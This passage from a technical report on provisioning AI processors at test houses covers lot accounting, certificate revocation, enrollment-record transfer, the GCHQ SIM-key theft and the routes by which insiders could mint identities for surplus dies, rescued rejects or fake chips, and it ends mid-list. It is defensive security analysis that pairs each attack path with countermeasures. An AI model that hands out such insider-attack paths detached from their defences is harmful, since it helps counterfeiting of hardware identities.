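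An insider who fully controls the test program could falsify all of these entries. The designer would then have to read the device IDs from the physical chips in both the good trays and the reject bags.

### Zero balancing and two-person handover

Zero balancing means accounting for every die that arrived. When the site closes a lot, the number of dies received minus the number shipped, returned to the client or destroyed should be zero.

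At the ASE site that Hsu describes, rejects travel with the good parts through the whole process, and the site updates the counts of each after every step. Before closing a production order, it does a zero-balance calculation that documents what happened to every part. UTAC records each lot as it enters and leaves every stage, from wafer grinding to the final visual inspection. Samples that engineers take off its line must either return to the step they came from or go into secure storage and then be destroyed.

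Counting chips is of little use if one person can take a chip and change the count. At ASE, an automated check or two employees must therefore acknowledge every handover, for defective parts as well as good ones. At UTAC, two material handlers move newly received wafers in a caged trolley with a combination lock.

UTAC's staff put packages that fail the visual inspection in a sealed bag and take them to a Reject Control Center in a locked trolley. They also seal and count the wafer skeletons, the remains of sawn wafers after the machine has picked the good dies. The site's list of protected assets includes the key to the center's compactor. The client chooses whether the site returns the rejects or destroys them under a qualified employee's supervision. ASE's destruction process leaves only pieces too small to help an attacker, according to Hsu, and cameras monitor the handling of rejects.

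The two-person rule fails if both people cooperate, and Hsu defines the bribery threat as an attacker who wins the support of one employee. The starting number may also be wrong, because at reception both sites count the boxes and check the seals but rely on shipping documents to identify the contents. If someone at the foundry added a wafer that appeared in no document, a later balance could still come to zero without it. The designer can prevent this by getting the number of wafers directly from the foundry and having the test house count them on arrival.

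Zero balancing also can't detect a swap. If an employee takes a reject with a working identity out of a bag and puts a dead chip in its place, the bag still contains the right number of chips. To detect the swap, someone has to read the device ID of every reject that still responds before the compactor destroys it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A production lot of 25 wafers with 60 dies each goes through wafer sort, packaging and the tests that follow. The provisioning server signs a certificate for each chip that passes the functional test.

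| Step | Units in | Units that continue | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer sort | 1,500 | 1,050 | 450 failed dies |
| Packaging | 1,050 | 1,040 | 10 damaged dies |
| Functional test and certificate | 1,040 | 995 | 45 failed packages |
| Burn-in and system-level test | 995 | 988 | 7 failed packages |

The site ships 988 chips and rejects 52 packages (45 + 7). Adding the 10 dies lost in packaging and the 450 that failed wafer sort gives 988 + 52 + 10 + 450 = 1,500, so the lot balances.

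The provisioning server's log, however, contains 1,005 signatures, ten more than the chips that passed the functional test. To find out why, the designer groups the entries by device ID and public key. The 1,005 signatures cover only 997 different pairs, so 8 of them are repeats.

The tester's log has a matching second run for each of the 8, and in each of those runs the fuse writer found the fuses already locked. These chips probably lost contact after the server signed the certificate but before they confirmed storing it. A second certificate for the same key doesn't create a new identity, so the repeat certificates are harmless in themselves.

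Most retests don't produce an extra signature, because the chip fails before it requests a certificate. If the site retested 70 packages once each, the detailed log would contain 1,110 runs for 1,040 packages, but perhaps only 8 extra signatures. Comparing the two totals therefore can't show whether retests account for the extra signatures, so the designer has to match each extra signature to a specific retest.

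Of the 997 pairs, 995 belong to the chips that passed. The other two also have valid certificates, but they belong to something else, and the production counts don't show them.

### Tracing the two unexplained certificates

The device ID in each request is the best starting point, because it determines which other records to check.

| The device ID belongs to | Possible explanation | What would settle it |
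|---|---|---|
| One of the 45 packages that failed functional test | The chip got its certificate in one run and failed the next, or someone requested a certificate after the failure | The order of events in the tester's log, and the package in the reject bag |
| One of the 460 dies that never reached functional test | Someone packaged a rejected die or used its ID elsewhere | The wafer skeleton, the scrap record and earlier versions of the map |
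| One of the 995 chips, but with another public key | The chip made a new key during a retest, or a second chip has the same ID | The public key of the chip in the tray, and the state of the fuses at each run |
| A die from another lot | The site mixed two lots or tested an engineering sample | The other lot's counts and tester log |
| No die that the foundry made | Someone invented the ID, or the program logged it wrongly | The foundry's wafer list and the designer's rules for IDs |

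Suppose the first certificate belongs to one of the 45 failed packages. The tester's log shows that the package's first run ended abnormally half a second after the server signed the certificate, and the retest found a broken memory connection. Two employees open the sealed bag, find the package and read the same device ID from its fuses. This is an ordinary fault, and the designer only has to revoke the certificate.

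Suppose the second ID encodes wafer 14, column 3, row 6, and the die there failed wafer sort. That die should still be on the skeleton of wafer 14. If the position is empty, the picking machine or a person removed the die, and earlier versions of the map may show whether somebody changed its code. If the die is still there, another device used its ID. An insider would also have needed whatever secret the server uses to authenticate requests, which suggests a theft at wafer sort or on the server.

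This evidence disappears once the site crushes the skeleton, so the designer should require the test house to keep all scrap until the server's log and the production counts agree. A photograph of every skeleton would also help, because the designer could later compare the holes with the map without visiting the plant.

The designer could prevent some of these cases rather than investigate them afterwards. In OpenTitan's process, an appliance can collect device IDs at wafer sort, and a cloud service later sends device IDs to the appliance at final test. If the designer removed failed dies from the IDs sent and had the appliance refuse all others, a request for the die on wafer 14 would fail immediately. An insider could still use the ID of a die that passed wafer sort and then broke during packaging, unless the site reported those losses before final test.

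### Revoking the certificates of failed chips

Seven chips in the example received their certificates properly, then failed burn-in or system-level test. Each has a device key and a certificate that will pass any check of the designer's signature. They are the most valuable rejects in the building to a thief, who would need no further access to the tester or the server. Some may also work well enough to sell, since a processor can fail system-level test because it is slightly too slow or because one of its memory stacks is faulty.

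If one of the seven chips left the site, nothing in the server's log would look unusual, because the designer authorised all seven signatures. Destroying the chips would solve the problem, but the designer would have to trust the destruction record. Revoking the certificates protects against a false record and takes almost no effort, so the designer should do both.

In OpenTitan's process, the designer issues a list of revoked certificates to the registry, which passes it on to the chips' owners. A verifier that never fetches the list will continue to accept the seven chips. These lists usually identify a certificate by its serial number. If one of the seven is also among the eight chips with repeated signatures, it may have two certificates with different serial numbers, and revoking only the later one would leave the earlier one valid. The designer should search the server's log for every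 certificate issued to that chip's public key.

The appliance in OpenTitan's process sends certificates to the registry as soon as provisioning succeeds, so the seven chips would look genuine there until the designer revoked them. The designer could instead mark new entries as pending until the chips ship. Another option is to sign certificates only after the last test. Only 988 would then be issued, and the seven chips would have none to revoke, but no later test would check whether each chip had stored its certificate correctly.

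The 45 packages that failed functional test should have no certificates, except any found by the investigation of the two extra signatures. They may still have device IDs and the secrets needed to request a certificate, so the test program should move them to the scrap state where the chip allows it.

### Which mismatches should stop a lot

Stopping a lot means holding the finished chips, the rejects and the wafer skeletons until someone explains the difference. At an assumed price of 30,000 dollars each, the 988 chips in the example are worth about 30 million dollars, so the designer can't stop production for every discrepancy.

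Differences that create no new identity and leave no chip missing are routine. They include more test runs than chips, coordinates that are off by the same amount across a wafer, dies that passed and were then inked, and repeated signatures for the same device ID and key when the tester's log records the retest. The site can correct these while production continues. A sudden increase in them still deserves attention. If 8 repeats in one lot became 80 in the next, the likely cause would be a worn socket or a bad network connection, but so many repeats would also make an improper one harder to spot.

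A missing bare die is harder to account for, because dies sometimes break during sawing and the pieces are difficult to count. However, a die of 8 square centimetres is about the size of a large postage stamp and is hard to lose. The designer should check the server's log for the missing die's ID and block any future request that uses it. If the log already contains a signature for that ID, the lot should stop.

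The lot should also stop if:

- the server signed a certificate for a die that failed wafer sort, or for an ID that matches no die
- one device ID has two public keys and the records don't show that a single chip made both
- a packaged reject with a valid certificate is missing
- more good units leave a step than entered it
- the map changes a die from fail to pass without a retest in the tester's log
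- the server signed certificates during a gap in the tester's log.

The two unexplained signatures in the example would meet this standard until the investigators traced both. Until then, one of the 988 chips in the trays might be a substitute, and the genuine chip might already have left the building.

The test house loses money while it holds a lot, so its staff shouldn't decide alone when to release it. The designer can write the stopping rules into the contract and withhold the shipping order until it has finished its own comparison. After shipment, the designer can still revoke a certificate but can no longer count the chips in one place.

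## Sending enrollment records back to the designer

A chip that leaves the test house with a valid certificate still needs an enrollment record in the designer's registry, or a verifier that looks it up will find nothing. The record starts with data from the chip and passes through several test-house computers before reaching the designer. Anyone who controls one of those computers may be able to add a false record or drop a genuine one.

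### What a record contains

Microchip sells small security chips with keys already inside, and it publishes the format of the records that it gives to buyers. The current version, in Microchip's *SecureElement Object*, has these main fields:

| Field | Microchip's example | Likely source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Model and part number | ATECC608C, ATECC608C-MAH22 | Order data |
| Manufacturer, provisioner and distributor | Company names | Order data |
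| Group ID | 359SCE55NV38H3CB | Order data |
| Provisioning time | 15 January 2024, 17:22:45 | Clock of the provisioning equipment |
| Unique ID (the device ID) | 0123f1822c38dd7a01 | The chip |
| Public keys | A list of keys | The chip, or the machine that made its keys |

Computers outside the chip can fill in most of these fields, so a record may combine a genuine key with the wrong part number.

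The certificate described in OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* contains more evidence from the chip. Besides the device ID and public key, it gives the chip's operating mode and hashes of its first two firmware stages. The designer can use the mode to reject a chip that still has debugging switched on. The certificate's end date is 31 December 9999, which means it never expires, so a false one that gets into the registry stays valid until somebody revokes it.

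The designer of an AI processor would also want the lot and wafer numbers, the IDs of any other dies in the package, and a status such as "shipped", "rejected" or "held".

### From the chip to the registry

In OpenTitan's design, the chip sends its device ID, public key and authentication code to the tester through a serial port. It repeats the message continuously, so the tester doesn't have to start listening at an exact moment. The tester passes the message to the provisioning appliance for signing. At the end of a successful run, the appliance sends the certificate over an encrypted connection to the registry, a cloud service. The registry proves its identity with TLS, the protocol that protects websites, and the appliance logs in with its own account. Someone who stole that account's password or key might be able to send records from another computer.

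The software published by OpenTitan (2024) includes a separate buffer service, which probably stores the appliance's messages during an outage. The records need little space, since ten testers that each finish a chip every 5 minutes produce 1,440 records in 12 hours, or about 14 megabytes at 10 kilobytes per record.

Losing the buffer is a bigger risk. If its disk fails during an outage, the site could ship genuine chips that aren't in the registry. The appliance should keep each record until the registry confirms receiving it, and should number the records. If the registry receives number 4,180 and then 4,183, the designer knows that two are missing. The numbers should come from a counter that the site's staff can't reset, such as one inside the HSM.

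At many sites, the production system instead collects the records of a whole lot into one file and puts it on a transfer server for the designer to download. UTAC exchanges confidential data with its customers over SFTP, which encrypts files in transit. Its SFTP server is in a locked rack in its own data centre, behind a biometric lock. These measures keep outsiders away from the files, but UTAC's administrators may be able to replace a file before the customer downloads it.

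A signed manifest is a batch file with one or more signatures that the receiver can check. The test house can send it by any route, and Chowdhury and colleagues mention Amazon's cloud storage as an alternative to SFTP. The signature stays with the file as evidence that the designer can check again years later, whereas an encrypted connection leaves no such evidence once it closes.

| Route | When the records arrive | Who could alter them first | If the connection fails |
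|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned batch file over SFTP | After a lot or a shift | Anyone who can write to the site's file servers | The file waits on the server |
| Signed manifest | After a lot or a shift | Anyone who can change the data before signing, or use the signing key | The file waits on the server |
| Live connection | Soon after each chip finishes | The provisioning server's administrator | The server stores the records |

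The live connection leaves an insider the least time to alter a record, and it lets the designer see the order in which chips finished. It works best with signatures, because a record buffered during an outage is as exposed as a file on a transfer server.

### Encryption and signatures

Encryption hides a record from people who shouldn't read it, but it doesn't show who wrote it. If the designer gives its sites a public key for encrypting files, anyone who has that key can encrypt a false record. A signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved the record and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't hide the contents. A record that contains only public keys mainly needs a signature, while one that contains secrets also needs encryption.

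Microchip signs each entry in its manifests separately. In the format set out in Microchip's *SignedSecureElement Object*, the signature covers the record and the instructions for checking it. Each entry also includes an unsigned, plain-text copy of the record's unique ID, which lets people search the file without decoding every record. If someone swaps the plain-text IDs of two entries, both signatures remain valid, but software that files the records by the plain-text ID will give each chip the other's key. The designer's software should take the ID from the signed record and reject any entry in which the two copies differ.

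Signing each entry separately also doesn't guarantee that the file is complete. An insider can delete an entry, or paste in a genuine one from another lot, without invalidating any of the signatures. The sender can make these changes detectable by also signing the whole file, including the number of entries.

### Who signs the record

How much a signature proves depends on what the signer knew. If only the test house signs, the signature shows that the file came from a computer there, and the designer has to trust that the computer listed real chips. The manifest in off-site certificate signing had the same weakness.

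A signature from the provisioning server is more trustworthy, because OpenTitan's appliance and the HSM in the CHIPS Alliance procedure both check the chip's authentication code before signing. The server's administrator might still be able to bypass the check.

A signature from the chip would be the best evidence, but a new chip has no certified key, only the secret it uses to compute its authentication code. The designer could ask for the chip's original message and code along with the certificate, and could check the code against the message on its own premises if it knows the secret. A compromised server would then have to forge the code too, although it might hold the secret needed to do so.

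The designer also has to know whose signature it is checking. Buyers can download the certificate for checking Microchip's manifests from the company's website. Buyers who make their own manifests can't use Microchip's private key, so they sign with a local key and share the matching certificate along with the file. An insider who can replace the file could then replace the certificate too. A designer that receives manifests from a test house should get the test house's certificate separately, before production starts.

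OpenTitan also lets chips sign their own certificates. Such a signature doesn't connect the chip to the designer, so verifiers have to check the chip's public key against the registry. With this arrangement, the designer can easily withdraw a single chip's identity, and a chip that needs a new key after an emergency firmware update can get a new certificate in the field. However, anyone who can write to the registry can also make a false chip look genuine without stealing a signing key. OpenTitan therefore requires the registry to accept certificates only from authenticated senders, and owners need a way to confirm that they are connected to the real registry.

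### Checks on arrival

The designer can check each file before adding its records to the registry. The last column assumes that one insider at the test house controls both the enrollment file and the shipping list.

| Check | What it catches | What the insider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Changes made after signing | Have a false record signed with the others |
| Expected lot | Records for a lot that the designer didn't order or has already closed | List a false chip under a current lot |
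| Allowed count | More chips than the wafers could have produced | Put a false chip in the place of a reject |
| Duplicate device ID | Two records that claim the same ID | Use the ID of a die that has no record |
| Duplicate public key | One key under two IDs | Give the false chip a new key |
| Late arrival | Records added after the lot has closed | Add the record during production, or blame an outage |
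| Agreement with shipping data | Registered chips that never shipped, and shipped chips with no record | Put the same false ID in both files |

The allowed count needs care because a file can legitimately list more chips than the site ships. Microchip warns that its manifests may include chips outside the customer's order, and even chips that it rejected and destroyed. In the invented lot used earlier, the site shipped 988 chips, but the provisioning server had certified 997 different pairs of device ID and public key. If the file lists all 997, it already has nine extra entries, and a tenth is easy to miss. If every entry had a status, the designer could compare the 988 marked "shipped" with the chips in the boxes and ask for evidence about the others.

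The response to a duplicate should depend on which fields match. If both the ID and the public key match, the server may have resent the record after an outage, and the designer can keep one entry. If only the ID matches, the software should hold both records and leave any existing entry unchanged, so that a later false record can't replace a genuine one. The designer also shouldn't assume that the first record is genuine, because an insider might register a false chip under an ID intercepted from a real one. If only the key matches, possible causes include a faulty random number generator, a provisioning server that supplied the same key twice and deliberate copying.

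For the late-arrival check, the designer should record when it received the file as well as the provisioning time inside it, because the site may control the clock that supplied the provisioning time. The designer can also have the server include in each record a hash of the previous one. Once the designer has received record 4,180, for example, nobody can insert an earlier record without breaking the chain of hashes. Records made during an outage can still be changed until the connection returns, so the designer should compare them with the tester's log more carefully than usual.

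Matching files from the same test house don't prove that either is correct, because an insider can add a 989th chip to both the enrollment file and the shipping list. The board factory that opens the boxes would find only 988 chips, so its own scan of the device IDs is much better evidence than the test house's list. The designer should likewise take the allowed count from the foundry's record of wafers. At UTAC, the customer's own freight company collects the finished goods, which gives the customer a chance to count the boxes, but the device IDs can't be read until the boxes are opened.

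Tom Katsioulas, chief executive of Archon Design Solutions, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain* that companies should prove custody by "linking certificates, not just passing device IDs". For example, the test house could sign a statement that it gave a particular chip to a board factory, and the factory could sign a receipt that refers to this statement. An insider at the test house could write the statement but not the factory's receipt. The article also mentions a SEMI standard, T26, for tracing how parts combine into larger products.

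### Records that contain secrets

The main danger to enrollment records that contain public keys is that someone alters them. Someone who steals the keys learns which chips exist and how many the designer makes, which may be commercially sensitive, but can't use the keys to answer a challenge in a chip's place.

Some enrollment records also contain secrets. An older version of Microchip's *SecureElement Object* had a field for a chip's encrypted secret keys, but the example for the current version doesn't. Encryption protects the keys in transit, but the computer that decrypts them for use becomes a target. OpenTitan's appliance may also send the designer the tokens that unlock each die for testing. A thief couldn't use these tokens to impersonate a chip but might use them to unlock one that is still in its locked test state.

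The patent *Onboarding software on secure devices to generate device identities* describes a key server that keeps a copy of the secret the factory puts in each chip. When a manufacturer registers a finished device and a hash of its software, the server calculates the device's public key from the secret and the hash, then signs a certificate for it. The server can do this without contacting the device. But if the device's private key depends only on the same secret and hash, a thief with both can calculate it too.

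PUFs can be used for either kind of record. If the chip uses its PUF to make a key pair, as in one of Intel's options, the record needs only the public key. In another method, the tester sends the chip many random challenges and records the PUF's response to each. To check the chip later, the designer sends one of these challenges and compares the response with the recorded one. The designer should use each challenge only once, so a table of 1,000 responses would last less than three years at one check a day.

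A thief who copies this table can answer every challenge the designer can issue, without having the chip. The tester collects all the responses, so an insider at the test house can copy them without intercepting the file. The table can be copied even if, as is usually claimed, nobody can clone the PUF circuit itself.

### The SIM card keys

Phone companies rely on enrollment records that contain secrets. Each SIM card has a secret key called Ki. The card maker puts the key on the card and gives the phone operator a copy, which the network uses to recognise the card and encrypt calls.

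The Intercept (2015) reported that the British intelligence agency GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had stolen such keys on their way from card makers to operators. It relied on secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to one of them, many card makers sent the keys by email or file transfer with encryption that GCHQ could break, and occasionally with none. GCHQ searched the email of employees at card makers and operators for these files. In a two-week trial in early 2010, it got 85,000 keys from six email addresses. The Intercept put the total for three months in the millions.

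The documents named Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards, as a target. In one slide, GCHQ claimed to have planted malware on several of the company's computers and added, "believe we have their entire network". Six days after the report, Gemalto (2015) replied that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened", but disputed much of the rest.

Gemalto said it had detected two sophisticated attacks in 2010. In June someone tried to spy on the office network of a French site, and in July someone sent a customer fake emails that appeared to come from Gemalto. The company said that the intruders reached only its office networks, where it did not store SIM keys, and that it found no breach of its production systems. It also said that by 2010 it normally sent keys through a secure transfer system, so the attacks could not have caused a massive theft of keys from Gemalto.

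Gemalto also found details in the documents that didn't match its operations. It had never sold cards to four of the twelve listed operators, including the Somali one from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys. The documents also placed its card-programming centres in three countries where it had none at the time. By its reading, SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one document, or about 2 per cent.

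Security experts quoted in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2015) doubted that six days were enough for a proper investigation. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union said that asking a security team which attacks it had noticed would not reveal a successful government attack. His objection to Gemalto's denial is fair, but GCHQ's slide is not conclusive either, since it records what its writer believed. The two accounts of the number of stolen keys are easier to reconcile, because The Intercept's figure of millions covered many companies, while Gemalto's denial of a massive theft covered only Gemalto.

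They also disagreed about which phones were at risk. Gemalto said that stolen keys could expose calls only on old 2G networks, and that most 2G cards in the listed countries were prepaid and lasted three to six months. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the claim about newer networks incorrect and said that "no encryption mechanism stands up to key theft". A 3G or 4G card also depends on a stored secret, so Gemalto could be right only if the networks used another secret that the thieves didn't have. The company mentioned customised algorithms but gave no details.

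Evidence from both GCHQ and Gemalto suggests that secure transfer worked. GCHQ's automated collection failed against Pakistani operators, although the agency already had some keys from two of them. GCHQ suggested in its own document that the operators might have switched to safer methods, and Gemalto confirmed that it was using its secure system with Pakistani operators at the time.

Each stolen key was a copy, so the genuine SIM card still worked and a count of cards at the factory would have shown none missing.

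## How an insider could create an identity for an unauthorised chip

An insider at a test house might try to obtain a new identity for a surplus die, a reject or a computer that imitates a chip, or might add a false record to an enrollment file. Unlike a stolen SIM key, a newly created identity belongs to no other device, so a conflict with a genuine device cannot reveal it. Each case assumes that the insider has an ordinary job at the site and perhaps one or two helpers, that the designer's staff are honest, and that the designer's signing key is safe.

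### Surplus dies

A surplus die is one that the foundry made without the designer's knowledge. It may work as well as any other die, so it can pass every test without anyone falsifying the results. The insider needs somebody at the foundry to make an extra wafer and somebody at the test house to load it using the documents of a genuine lot. In OpenTitan's design, the same secret token unlocks every new die, so unlocking the surplus dies is no obstacle.

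The insider must also divert the memory stacks and package that each AI processor needs, and the plant's material records may then show more memory used than the shipped chips contain. If the lot already has its full 25 wafers, the device IDs for the surplus wafer must either reuse a wafer number, which creates duplicate IDs, or use the number of a lot that the designer never ordered. The provisioning server can block both by signing only for IDs on the designer's list, and only for one key per ID. The list should cover only the wafers that the designer paid for, because a lot with fewer than 25 wafers leaves unused wafer numbers that an insider could assign to surplus wafers.

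A dishonest site can also misreport its yield. Rahman, Forte and colleagues (2014), in *CSST*, point out that under earlier schemes for locking chips, a site could claim that many chips had failed and ask for more keys. In the invented lot used earlier, 45 of 1,040 packages failed the functional test. If the site reported 55, the designer would probably not notice, since chance typically moves the number by six or seven. Over 20 such lots, the site would report 200 extra failures, while chance would typically move the total by only about 30. Real yields vary more than this, so the designer might need more lots to be sure. The reject bags would give quicker evidence, because they would either be ten chips short or contain ten that work.

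### Rejects rescued from scrap

This path doesn't require anyone at the foundry. The insider needs a rejected chip, time on a tester that can reach the provisioning server, and a way to make the test program treat a failure as a pass. Staff who handle scrap are rarely allowed to change a test program, so the job probably takes two people, unless an engineer can sign out rejects to study why they failed.

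Enrolling a failed die is easiest to block when the die fails its test, because the program can then put the chip in the scrap state. OpenTitan chips authenticate certificate requests only in a development or production state, so a scrapped chip can't make an authenticated request. If the program doesn't scrap the chip, the server could still refuse the IDs of failed dies. But the server gets the test results from the tester, so an insider who falsifies them also defeats this check.

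CSST avoids the problem by letting the designer decide which chips pass:

1. At wafer sort, each die generates a random number, stores it permanently and outputs a copy encrypted with the designer's public key. The number locks the die's normal functions and scrambles its test results.
2. The foundry tests all the dies and sends the designer their IDs, encrypted numbers and scrambled results.
3. The designer decrypts the numbers, calculates what each good die should have answered and tells the foundry which dies passed.
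4. After packaging, the designer sends another random number that changes the scrambling, so the site can't reuse the results from wafer sort.
5. The site tests the packages and returns the results. The designer sends an individual unlocking key for each chip that passed.

A site gains nothing by reporting a good chip as bad, because the chip stays locked. Surplus dies would still pass testing, so Rahman and colleagues have the designer limit the number of keys.

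The scheme slows production because the site can't sort a wafer until the designer replies. The site's engineers also can't read the results when they need to investigate a fault. An earlier version required an exchange with the designer for every die, which Rahman and colleagues considered a major obstacle. CSST sends the data in batches instead.

If a die rescued from the rejects does get a certificate, the server's log will contain a signature for a failed die, and that die will be missing from the scrap.

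### A signature for something that is not a chip

An insider could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and ask the server to certify the public key. They would need access to the test-floor network, a login that the server accepts and whatever secret the chips use to authenticate their requests. They wouldn't need any dies, so the supply of dies doesn't limit the number of false identities. Zero balancing wouldn't detect this, because no parts would be missing.

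A signature issued without a chip on the tester should have no matching run in the tester's log, and the number of packages that entered the test will be smaller than the number of signatures. The insider could invent a run, but would also have to invent believable measurements and a place for the chip in the lot.

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes a related threat, in which a dishonest test site reads a chip's ID during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. It proposes keeping the chip physically inside an HSM throughout registration and encrypting the chip's messages to an outside server. A large processor would need a specially built HSM with a socket and a power supply, and the method can't be used while the dies are still on the wafer.

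Richardson distinguishes unauthorised signing from the theft of a signing key. After an unauthorised signature, the authority still has sole control of its key, so it can revoke the false certificate and carry on. But it first has to identify the false certificate.

### Records added before the designer receives them

To add a false record, an insider needs only permission to write to a file or database, which an administrator may have without entering the test floor. The record is useless on its own if verifiers require a certificate, but if the designer signs certificates off-site, its own signing facility may issue a valid certificate based on the false record.

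Trippel and colleagues list storing requests to sign later as one option. This gives an administrator more time to add a request, unless the designer checks each chip's authentication code just before signing. An added record has no matching entry in the provisioning server's log, unless the same administrator can edit the log.

### What each defence stops

Designers have four main defences, and none of them covers every path.

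| Defence | Surplus die | Rescued reject | Imitation of a chip | Added record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing quota for each lot | Limits the number | Limits the number | Limits the number | Helps only if the registry also knows the count |
| Requests that only a real die can authenticate | No effect | No effect if the die still works | Stops it while the secret is safe | Stops it if someone checks the code on arrival |
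| Server that the site can't administer | Protects the quota and the log | Protects the quota and the log | Protects the quota and the log | Stops it if records go straight to the designer |
| Two-person approval | Requires another insider to raise the quota | Requires another insider to change the program | Requires another insider to open a false lot | Requires another insider to release the file |

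### Signing quotas

A quota is the maximum number of signatures for one lot. Microchip offers a similar limit to customers whose contract manufacturers program their FPGAs. Microchip's *Secure Production Programming Solution (SPPS) User Guide* describes the system as suitable for sites "where insiders might be present". Microchip's *Job Preparation* explains that the customer prepares a programming job and permits one particular HSM at the manufacturer to run it on a set number of devices. According to Microchip's *Preventing Overbuilding*, the HSM holds both the limit and the running count, and nobody can clone them.

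The programming job ends when it reaches its production limit. According to Microchip's *Production*, each programmed device also produces a certificate of conformance with an authentication code, which the customer's own HSM can check. NXP sells a comparable system that keeps the production limit on a smart card.

Both systems start with chips that already have an identity. NXP's tool accepts only chips with a built-in NXP certificate. Microsemi, which Microchip later bought, used HSMs to give its chips factory keys and certificates at wafer sort and package test, according to an announcement in EEJournal (2016). A quota at a test house has to work at this earlier stage, when the chip has no certificate to check. Insiders can still send false requests to an HSM that has no quota and no way to check them, so Microsemi's claim in the announcement that HSMs "effectively remove the vulnerability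 posed by insiders" is too strong.

The quota is difficult to set. In the invented lot, the designer expects 995 of the 1,040 packages to pass. A quota of 1,040 would never interrupt production but would leave about 45 spare signatures. A quota of 1,008 would leave about 13, but it would run out early in about one lot in 50 if only chance affects the yield. Ten testers that each take 5 minutes per chip finish 120 chips an hour, so a two-hour wait for the designer to raise the quota would delay 240 chips.

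Tying each signature to a device ID is better. The server can then approve all 1,040 packages, and an insider can use the 45 spare signatures only with the IDs of chips that failed. The quota should count different keys, not signatures, so that retesting a chip doesn't use up another place. The designer also has to cancel unused places when the lot closes, or anyone who kept a reject could still use them.

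### Requests that only a real die can authenticate

In Caliptra, the chip uses a "vendor secret" in its hardware key store to calculate the authentication code on its request, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. The name suggests that all of a vendor's chips may share the secret, whereas OpenTitan gives each die its own at wafer sort for the same purpose. If the vendor secret is shared and is part of the circuit design, the foundry may be able to find it. The code would then show only that the sender knows a secret that the foundry also knows.

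Individual secrets are safer but require a provisioning server at wafer sort as well as at final test. If different companies perform the two steps, the designer has to install and maintain equipment at both. Some dies will also fail because their secret was written incorrectly.

The extra circuits need little space. *PROTECTS* (2023), a proposal for loading secrets at untrusted test sites, reports that its additions increased a sample chip's area by 0.36 per cent and its power use by 0.54 per cent. On an AI processor of 8 square centimetres, 0.36 per cent would be about 3 square millimetres, but the real share should be smaller because the circuits wouldn't have to grow with the chip.

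### A server that the site can't administer

A quota is of little use if the site's own administrator can reset it. Keyfactor, which sells certificate software, describes a factory-floor server that only the device manufacturer, not the contract manufacturer, can access. It contains an HSM and an encrypted disk, and produces counters and reports. OpenTitan's provisioning appliance has a similar role.

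Keyfactor's server can also create keys and sign certificate requests for devices. This helps devices that can't do it themselves, but the request is then no longer evidence that a device exists. Designers should therefore have the chip authenticate its own request, even if they fully control the server.

The main drawback is that the designer has to maintain the server. If it fails at night, the site's technicians can't log in to repair it, so the designer needs staff on call and probably a spare server in the building. The site still controls the power, the network and the room, so its staff can delay messages or disconnect the server. The designer has to decide whether testing may continue without it.

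### Two-person approval

It isn't practical for two people to approve every signature, since ten testers would send them a request every 30 seconds and they would soon stop checking them. Approval works better for rare decisions, such as opening a lot, raising its quota, releasing a test program or loading new keys into the HSM. At least one of the two approvers should work for the designer, because two colleagues at the site may have the same manager, who could pressure both of them to get a late shipment out.

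The delay depends on how hard it is to gather the approvers. Richardson warns that signing with an offline key may take days, or possibly months if several people have to bring their own keys to open a locked room. Delays may also encourage engineers to build workarounds, so a quota that is slightly too generous may be safer than one that staff have to raise every week. After enough routine requests, the second person is also likely to agree without checking.

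### Collusion between the foundry and the test house

OpenTitan assumes that the foundry and the test house don't collude to attack the chip's authentication. This assumption doesn't cover employees of the two companies cooperating to supply surplus dies. Every request would then come from a real die with a real secret, so only the quota and the list of approved IDs could block it.

OpenTitan's wafer authentication secret also doesn't help against false requests if one test house does both wafer sort and final test, because its staff already handle the secret. If two companies do the work, collusion between their employees could still be easy. The secrets for a lot of 1,500 dies take up 48 kilobytes, so an employee at wafer sort could send them to someone at the other site without moving any dies. The two employees need not know each other if an outsider bribes both or breaks into both networks.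 Large companies have strong commercial reasons not to cheat their customers, so it is reasonable to assume that they won't conspire. It is much less reasonable to assume this of everyone who works for them. OpenTitan's older document mentions "some mitigations" but leaves out the details of the authentication method, so outsiders can't easily judge them.

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues), published in June 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a way to compare such alliances. The analyst starts with every relevant adversary working together and gives this a severity of 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. The analyst then removes one adversary at a time and gives each smaller group a lower score. In one example, a hardware Trojan (a harmful circuit hidden in a chip), the severity drops to 8 without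 the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer.

These numbers are only a ranking. They indicate that losing the designer weakens the alliance more than losing the manufacturer, but not necessarily twice as much. Rekhi and colleagues chose a relative scale because some analysts care most about the time an attack takes and others about its chance of success.

The paper covers only Trojans and the theft of chip designs, so it gives no score for minting. It also treats testing and loading secrets as separate stages, though a test house often does both. If its method were applied to minting, a foundry acting alone would probably rank near the bottom, because it can make surplus dies but can't get them certified unless it also runs the final test. A test house acting alone would rank higher because it has rejects and access to the server. The two together would rank higher still, and a group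 that also included someone at the designer who sets the quotas would rank at the top.

The design-theft attacks that Rekhi and colleagues describe are also relevant to CSST. An attacker studies a working chip, which anyone can buy once the product is on sale, to work out how to unlock the design. The main attack they cite dates from 2015, a year after CSST, so a designer would have to check whether CSST's locks still resist such attacks.

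### The dispute over first power-on authentication

OpenTitan's weak step is the delivery of the first secret, because the die does not yet have a key to receive it privately. Sami, Rahman and colleagues proposed a solution in *POCA* (2021). They claim it is the first protocol to authenticate chips at an untrusted foundry and is "resistant to all possible attacks known to us as of today".

In *SAP* (Sami, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), each chip contains a response generator, a circuit that turns a challenge into an answer. The designer calculates many challenges and answers in advance and sends them to a hardware security module (HSM) on the test floor.

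1. The HSM picks an unused challenge, sends it to the chip with a device ID and starts a timer.
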